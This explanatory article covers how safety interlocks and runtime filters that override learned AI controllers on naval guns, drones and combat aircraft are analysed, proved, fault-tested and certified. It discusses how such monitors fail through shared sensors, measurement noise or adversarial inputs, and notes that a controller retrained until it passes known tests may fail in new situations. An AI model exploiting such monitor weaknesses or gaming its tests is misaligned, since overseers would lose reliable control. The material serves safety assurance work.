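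| Controller | Using the simulated position | Using the drone's measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-seeking, with filter | Simulated craft stayed 10 m away, but the drone strayed closer | Both strayed inside 10 m, then settled near the boundary |
| Trained, without filter | Drone followed the path with small deviations | Drone headed for the cage wall until a second filter intervened |
| Trained, with filter | Filter often limited speed, and the craft inspected fewer points | Drone again approached the wall, and the second filter intervened |

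The filter prevented a collision even with a controller meant to cause one, but it did not keep the spacecraft outside the boundary once it used real measurements. Like the error in the ship gun's bearing, noise in the drone's position measurements used up a margin that the proof assumed. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a version of the filter that allows for disturbances.

The second filter, which belonged to the laboratory, ran on the drone and used a model of how a drone moves to prevent collisions with the walls. The first filter had no information about the walls because it was designed for a mission in space, so it could have worked perfectly and still let the drone crash. The second filter caught a hazard missing from the first one's specification, which is a good reason for people to consider the physical machine separately from its mission. However, the two filters were not necessarily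 independent, because both may have used the motion-capture cameras.

The programme's later summary, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), says that the controller stayed on task "while adhering to safety constraints". This conflicts with the measured-position run in which the craft strayed inside 10 m. A navy that read only the summary could easily conclude that the filter needed no extra margin.

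The same programme built an interface that lets an operator change the filter's limits, reorder their priorities or switch them off during a mission. This is useful if a spacecraft has to break a minor limit to avoid a collision. With such an interface on a gun, an operator could mistakenly remove the no-fire zone around the mast.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft and the SAMURAI project

An uncrewed combat aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so it relies more heavily on an automatic override. The US Air Force is testing two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, that are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. An Air Force notice from February 2026 concerns the programme's weapons integration testing. This testing makes the design of the safeguards more pressing but is not evidence of how well they work.

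The most directly relevant project is SAMURAI, an agreement between the United States and Japan that sets out a framework for research on runtime assurance for drones with AI. The two countries formalised it on 22 September 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety*. FlightGlobal describes an override that would switch a misbehaving AI to a "trusted fallback mode". In July 2026, the Air Force's news list for the project still contained only the signing, with no flight results.

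Separately from SAMURAI, Japan tested five Subaru drones in 2025, both in autonomous flight and in teaming with a crewed aircraft (The Aviationist, *Japan Tests Subaru’s Drones in MUM-T and Autonomous Flight Trials*, 2025). A Japanese roadmap for AI combat-support drones planned further flight tests from 2026, according to Australian Defence Magazine (2025).

According to slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense, air combat is difficult for AI because pilots cannot see everything, what they do see contains errors, and the results of their actions come later. An override has the same difficulties if it has to judge another aircraft's position or intentions. Auto GCAS largely avoids them because it needs only a map and data on its own aircraft's movement.

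None of these flight records concerns an override that prevents a weapon release. A mistaken pull-up usually delays a pilot by a few seconds, but nobody can take back a shot that an interlock wrongly allowed. Testers could still use the method behind the 1,670 pull-ups. They could unload the ship's gun, replace the primer with a voltmeter, let the learned controller run whole engagements against real aircraft and boats, and record every dangerous request that the interlock blocked or missed.

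## How an interlock and its independence are verified

Trials with an unloaded gun show how the interlock handles the boats and aircraft present that day. Before accepting the gun, a navy also needs evidence about other situations, and about whether one fault could defeat both the controller and the interlock. Engineers usually begin by listing the hazards and deciding how much evidence each one needs.

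### Severity and software control

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's general standard for system safety, sorts possible accidents into four severity categories by their effects on people, property and the environment.

| Severity | Effect on people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
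| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Lesser injury | Under $100,000 |

Under the standard, engineers assess hardware by combining severity with probability. For software, they combine severity with the amount of control the software has, because past data rarely show how often a particular software function will fail.

| Software control category | What the software does | Example on the ship |
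|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time | A controller wired straight to the firing circuit |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | A controller with one interlock |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant safeguards for each hazard | A controller that needs the officer's panel and two independent interlocks to agree |
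| 4. Influential | Provides information that people use to make decisions | A display that recommends targets |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazards | A program that counts stored spare parts |

Together, the two categories determine how much checking the software needs. At the most demanding level, analysts examine its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. The standard requires this level for catastrophic hazards, such as a shot at the ship's helicopter, in both the first and second control categories. Adding one interlock therefore does not reduce the required work on the controller. For the same hazard in the third category, analysts do not have to examine the code.

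This gives the developer of a learned controller a strong reason to claim the third category, because reading the code reveals little about behaviour that comes from training. But the claim requires independent safeguards. If both interlocks get the helicopter's position from the same radar, the controller belongs in the second category at best. According to the Department of Defense guide, using AI does not reduce the rigour the standard requires.

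GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an edition of MIL-STD-882E dated 27 September 2023 as active, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* notes that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. The standard may change. A military working group was due to recommend in 2024 whether to revise it or replace some or all of it with non-government standards, according to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

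### Looking for unsafe commands

A fault tree can easily miss accidents in which every part works as specified. In *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), analysts look for unsafe commands. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 27-program experiment, developed the method. Analysts draw a diagram of all the people and machines that control something, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. They then consider four ways each signal could be unsafe. For the "clear" signal from the gun's interlock, these might be as follows.

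| Problem with the signal | Example |
|---|---|
| On when it should be off | The barrel points at the mast, but the interlock permits fire |
| Off when it should be on | A missile approaches over open water, but the interlock blocks fire |
| Wrong timing | The signal goes off 0.2 seconds after the barrel enters the no-fire zone |
| Wrong duration | The signal cuts out halfway through a burst, and the missile survives |

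The analysts work out how each problem could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a neural network with runtime assurance, which they describe as a first. They analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation behind a crewed lead aircraft, while a filter prevented collisions and kept the jet inside the test range. A separate monitor would hand control to a safety pilot if the jet exceeded limits on quantities such as airspeed or roll rate.

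The analysis identified six hazards. The jet could get too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its airspace, manoeuvre too violently, lose its test data or fail to carry out the plan. Hobbs and colleagues then derived requirements for the filter. It has to correct any command that would cause a collision or take the jet out of the range, without exceeding what the aircraft and pilot can withstand. It should act only when necessary. If it fails, it has to alert the pilot and send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control.

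The analysis also found a problem with changing the limits during a flight. The crew might set a new boundary when the jet is already too close to it to turn back in time, so the interface has to check the boundary before sending it to the filter. The gun needs a similar check in case the officer sets a new no-fire zone while the barrel is inside it.

The filter is meant to be "completely independent" of the neural network's control structure. But in the diagram, one signal carries the positions of both aircraft to the network, the filter, the monitor and the crew. An error in that signal could mislead all of them. The requirements include checks that the data are reasonable, but a position 100 m off could pass those checks.

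The safety pilot's view from the cockpit is the main safeguard that does not depend on this signal. To preserve that view, the jet should stay at or below the lead aircraft's altitude when the two are close. Developers use this "soft" constraint in training the network, but the filter does not enforce it. A designer who wants an independent check on the position data has good reason to make the filter enforce the altitude constraint.

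### What formal proof covers

STPA produces requirements, and engineers then have to show that the interlock meets them. A *formal proof* is a mathematical demonstration that a design has some property for every possible input, including untested ones. On the ship's gun, engineers could use formal proofs to verify the interlock's logic, its code and its separation from other software.

Suppose the logic should let voltage through only if the latest position reading is outside the no-fire zone and less than 50 milliseconds old. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a design can reach, can look for any sequence of events that leaves the circuit closed when it should be open. When modeling the design, engineers let the controller's request change to any value at any moment, so the result holds for any controller, as the barrier condition does.

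The code may still differ from the logic. Suppose the interlock's computer counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number and treats a reading as too old when the count exceeds the reading's time by more than 50. The count returns to zero after

$$2^{32}\ \text{ms} \approx 49.7\ \text{days}$$

If the position sensor fails on day 49, the interlock correctly blocks fire. A few hours later the counter returns to zero, which is less than the time of the last reading, so that reading no longer looks too old. The interlock may then permit fire based on where the barrel was pointing hours earlier. A week of testing would not reveal this fault. An attempt to prove the rule for every value of the counter would fail, and the proof tool could report the values that break it.

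If the interlock shares a processor with other programs, engineers also need to prove that those programs cannot write to its memory or use up its processor time. Giving the interlock its own processor makes most of this proof unnecessary.

Each proof assumes facts about the physical world.

| What engineers prove | What they assume |
|---|---|
| The interlock blocks fire when the reading is inside the stored zone | The stored zone matches the ship, and the sensor reads correctly |
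| The code follows the rule for every reading and counter value | The compiler and processor work correctly |
| Other programs cannot change the interlock's memory | No power surge changes it either |
| The "clear" signal goes off within 10 milliseconds | The relay then opens, because its contacts have not welded together |

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of learned controllers directly. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, describes tools that check whether a neural network satisfies a stated property for all possible inputs. Such tools have worked on an aircraft collision-avoidance network that is small by modern standards, but checking every input becomes impractical for large networks.

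The alternative is to leave the network unproved and verify a monitor that intercepts its unsafe actions. Kroll and Berzins find this promising even for machines of realistic size. They consider it much harder to establish that the model used in a proof matches the real world. A surveyor can check the model of the gun's mast with a sight in the bore, but nobody can survey in advance all the boats that might sail past.

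### Making shared parts fail

A proof about the interlock does not establish that it is independent of the controller. To find possible common causes of failure, an analyst lists everything each device needs, including sensor data, electrical power, time signals, cooling and software updates, and traces each item back to its source. Anything that both devices need could cause both to fail.

Testers can then inject faults into the real gun. With the gun unloaded and a voltmeter in place of the primer, they make each shared part fail while recording the controller's requests and the interlock's response.

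| Shared part | Faults to inject | Dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | No data, a frozen picture, or every bearing 3° too high | Both devices misplace the helicopter, and the interlock permits a shot at it |
| Clock | Stopped, slow, or suddenly jumping | The controller and the interlock both use an old position as if it were current |
| Power supply | A complete cut, a drop to half voltage, or a surge | The controller requests fire by mistake while the interlock's relay stays closed |

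Testers need to record the outputs of both the interlock and the controller, because a voltmeter at the primer alone can miss an interlock failure. Suppose a fault makes the interlock permit fire towards a helicopter it should protect, but the controller does not request fire. No voltage reaches the primer, so the gun appears to pass the test. A retrained controller might request fire the next time the fault occurs, and the interlock would not block it.

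Testing partial faults often reveals more than testing complete ones. A relay typically needs more voltage to close than to stay closed. If a 24-volt supply fails completely, the relay springs open and the gun can't fire. If the supply drops to 12 volts, the interlock's computer might freeze with its "clear" signal on, while the relay still has enough voltage to stay closed. Testers would miss this fault if they only cut the power completely.

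Testers should also inject readings that look impossible but could be true. Kroll and Berzins recount how Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed. The way the aircraft's systems handled extreme values stopped the stall warning when the nose was exceptionally high. Lowering the nose, the right response, could restart the warning.

A fault that the equipment detects can still cause an accident if nobody acts on the alarm. Before a train collision in Washington killed nine people in 2009, the control system had reported a faulty track circuit at the site. According to Kroll and Berzins, dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week. A test of the gun's fault detection should therefore be run with the gun's normal crew and the normal number of false alarms.

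Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. With 40 parts that can each fail in five ways, there are 200 single faults but 19,500 pairs of faults in different parts. If each test takes ten minutes, the single faults take about 33 hours of continuous testing and the pairs about 135 days. Testers can cover all the single faults and choose the pairs that seem most likely or most dangerous. They may still miss a shared cause that does not appear on any drawing, such as a pipe that could burst above both computers.

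### The 3/n rule

Fault injection reveals what happens after a fault, but it does not measure how often the gun will fail in service. For that, testers need trials that represent real use. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure probability that $n$ successes leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

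$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a failure probability below about 1%, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1%. A claim of one in a million needs about three million trials, as in the fuze example. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes 5.7 years. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the same claim needs about 4.7 million trials.

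The trials must also be independent, and they must test the interlock. Three thousand camera images from one afternoon share the same light and sea, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If the controller makes a hazardous request in only one engagement in 1,000, 3,000 engagements test the interlock about three times.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two separately tested devices is valid only if the devices fail independently, and separate trials provide no evidence of that. If 3,000 trials of each device support a failure probability below 0.001, multiplying gives one in a million for the pair after 6,000 trials, instead of the three million needed to test them together. (The confidence that both limits hold is also lower, at about 90%.) If testers run both devices together for 3,000 trials without an accident, they can claim only one in 1,000 for the pair,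 but they don't have to assume independence.

### How old results lose their value

The rule also assumes that future use will resemble the trials. Suppose the ship's gun passes 3,000 joint trials, 2,970 on the open sea and 30 near harbours, which matches how the navy expects to use it. The trials support a failure probability below 0.1%. The navy then sends the ship to a coastal war, where half of all engagements take place near harbours. Thirty successes near harbours leave a failure probability there of up to about 10%, so the overall limit rises to about

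$$0.5 \times 0.10 = 5\%$$

even if the gun never fails on the open sea. The old results now support a claim about 50 times weaker, although nobody has changed the gun. To get back to 0.1%, the testers would need about 1,500 harbour trials without a failure, again assuming that the gun never fails at sea.

*Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) reports a similar problem with military risk analysis. Nearly all methods assume that the probability of an unwanted event stays constant, but hostile action is much more likely in war than in peacetime. The paper found no method that allowed for this difference.

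Earlier test results lose more of their value when the controller is retrained than when the weapon moves to a new battlefield. Testers can still use the 30 harbour trials if the weapon moves to another sea. But a retrained controller may behave differently in any situation, so trials of the old version no longer give a statistical limit for the new one, though they still help testers choose which situations to test again.

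### A runtime filter and the airworthiness rules

If the gun were on an uncrewed aircraft, its developers would also face *MIL-HDBK-516C*, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, compared these criteria with a neural network controller and a filter that makes the smallest safe change to its commands. They found that the handbook generally assumes an argument of the form

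$$C \land V \;\therefore\; P$$

where $C$ means that engineers have verified the controller, $V$ that they have verified the vehicle, and $P$ that the aircraft behaves safely. Nobody can fully verify a complicated neural network in this way. With a filter, the argument becomes

$$C' \land R \land V' \;\therefore\; P$$

where $R$ means that engineers have verified the filter, and $C'$ and $V'$ are requirements on the controller and vehicle that may be easier to verify.

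The researchers examined the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems and found two criteria that a developer could not practically meet for a complex neural network by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify all the integrated system's functions.

Rowanhill and colleagues constructed an *assurance argument* for these criteria. Such an argument breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The main claim is that the filter's output keeps the vehicle within its safety constraints even if the network's command is unsafe. This claim applies only while the vehicle carries out commands correctly and the system stays in continuous control.

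They say the argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in their breakdown add up to 55. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analysis. Much of the rest concerns whether the models, simulations and assumptions are good enough. To show that a barrier function is correct, for example, developers need evidence about how the vehicle moves, how strong disturbances can be and how closely the vehicle follows commands.

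The result is a plan for collecting evidence and does not certify a real aircraft. For criterion 14.3.3, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. The researchers covered two sections of the handbook, neither of them on armament, and did not have time to analyse many other important ones. Their work is still useful to a designer because most of the criteria they examined did not need a new kind of argument.

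### Precept 13 and retesting after a change

The airworthiness argument is harder to maintain if the controller keeps learning in service. Under design safety precept 13 of the Department of Defense guide, newly learned behaviour should not affect an unmanned system's safety functions until someone has validated it. The system may store what it learns for later analysis. Under a related precept, the operator should be able to disable learning.

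Learning in service can also make identical machines different. If 20 ships have the same gun and each controller learns from its own engagements, the navy soon has 20 different controllers, and tests of one no longer apply to the other 19. The guide suggests considering whether to make machines of the same type match again after validating new behaviour.

The guide is less consistent about learning during a mission. It says a system must not be able to act on new behaviour before validation, but also that commanders may enable learning if its value to the mission justifies the risk of unvalidated decisions. One way to reconcile the two is to allow such learning only for functions that do not affect safety.

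It is not always obvious which functions are safety functions. If the interlock blocks every shot at the mast, a developer can reasonably argue that aiming is not a safety function in that case. But aiming is a safety function when the target could be a fishing boat that the interlock detects only some of the time, because retraining can reduce the interlock's coverage, as further training did in the simulated car.

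Under a separate precept, programmes should assess the safety of upgrades and design changes. For the gun, the work this takes would depend on the change.

| Evidence | After retraining | After a shipyard adds a crane | In a new theatre of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the interlock's code | Still valid | Still valid, but the stored zone needs a new survey | Still valid |
| Fault injection | Repeat wherever the controller's response matters | Repeat for any wiring or sensor the work affected | Add new threats, such as jamming |
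| Joint trials | Start again for hazards the interlock only partly blocks | Repeat near the crane | Add trials for situations that are now common |

The argument for testing the controller and interlock together after each change is that each can do better in its own tests while the pair performs worse. The main objection is delay, since a controller with a known fault stays in service while its replacement is tested. Limiting the new joint trials to hazards that the interlock only partly blocks would save time without weakening the evidence much.

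Testers also need to keep some situations secret from the developers. If developers see every failure and retrain the controller until it passes, the test becomes part of the training. The controller may then pass 3,000 trials in familiar situations but fail in the first new harbour it enters.

### Review boards and hazards without a remedy

Armed forces also have reviewers from outside the development team check the evidence. The US Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines a programme's safety evidence and makes recommendations before the weapon moves to its next stage. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees the board, must understand how likely accidents are and make decisions about risk.

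The Naval Postgraduate School study that criticised constant probabilities aimed to guide such decisions about AI. Berzins reported on 31 December 2021 that existing knowledge did "not yet provide effective mitigations for several of these hazards". One hazard was the *adversarial example*, an input that an attacker designs to make a neural network give the wrong answer. The researchers developed a defence that they said outperformed all earlier methods, but they did not regard the problem as solved. They also had no established way to check whether training data covered the real events that matter for safety.

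Adversarial examples are a good reason to give the interlock a different kind of sensor from the controller's. An enemy might paint a fishing boat with a pattern that makes the gun's camera software classify the boat as a missile. An interlock that blocks fire on any target its own radar measures at less than 200 m/s would still block fire on the boat. If the interlock relied on a second camera and neural network, it might be fooled too.

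The study also found that people often lacked the awareness they needed to take over suddenly from an automatic system, and that their manual skills declined without practice. It recommended emergency training during routine operation and earlier warnings from the machine. Trials of the gun's human-directed mode should therefore use a crew that has been watching the automatic system for hours, not one that has just practised aiming.

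The project's full report, published in December 2022, was only slightly more encouraging. Kroll and Berzins found progress but "no complete solutions for mitigating the known hazards". They advised designers to add fault detection and backup systems, and to assess whether these are adequate, rather than assume the AI component is reliable. This advice supports using interlocks but leaves open how to show that they are independent.

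In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues find a similar gap in how the Royal Navy accepts risk. Officers called *duty holders* can approve certain risks to life, with more serious risks going to more senior officers. One set of authorities certifies equipment as safe to operate, and another trains people to operate it safely. Neither is equipped to assess a learned controller, because the usual software certification does not suit unpredictable decisions and training authorities are not set up to check training data.

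Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of approval, for systems that are "safe to operate itself safely". When they published the proposal, they were still testing it through interviews with duty holders, developers and other experts. Their preliminary analysis suggests that some autonomous systems will never qualify, so they advise developers to consider first whether the task needs autonomy.
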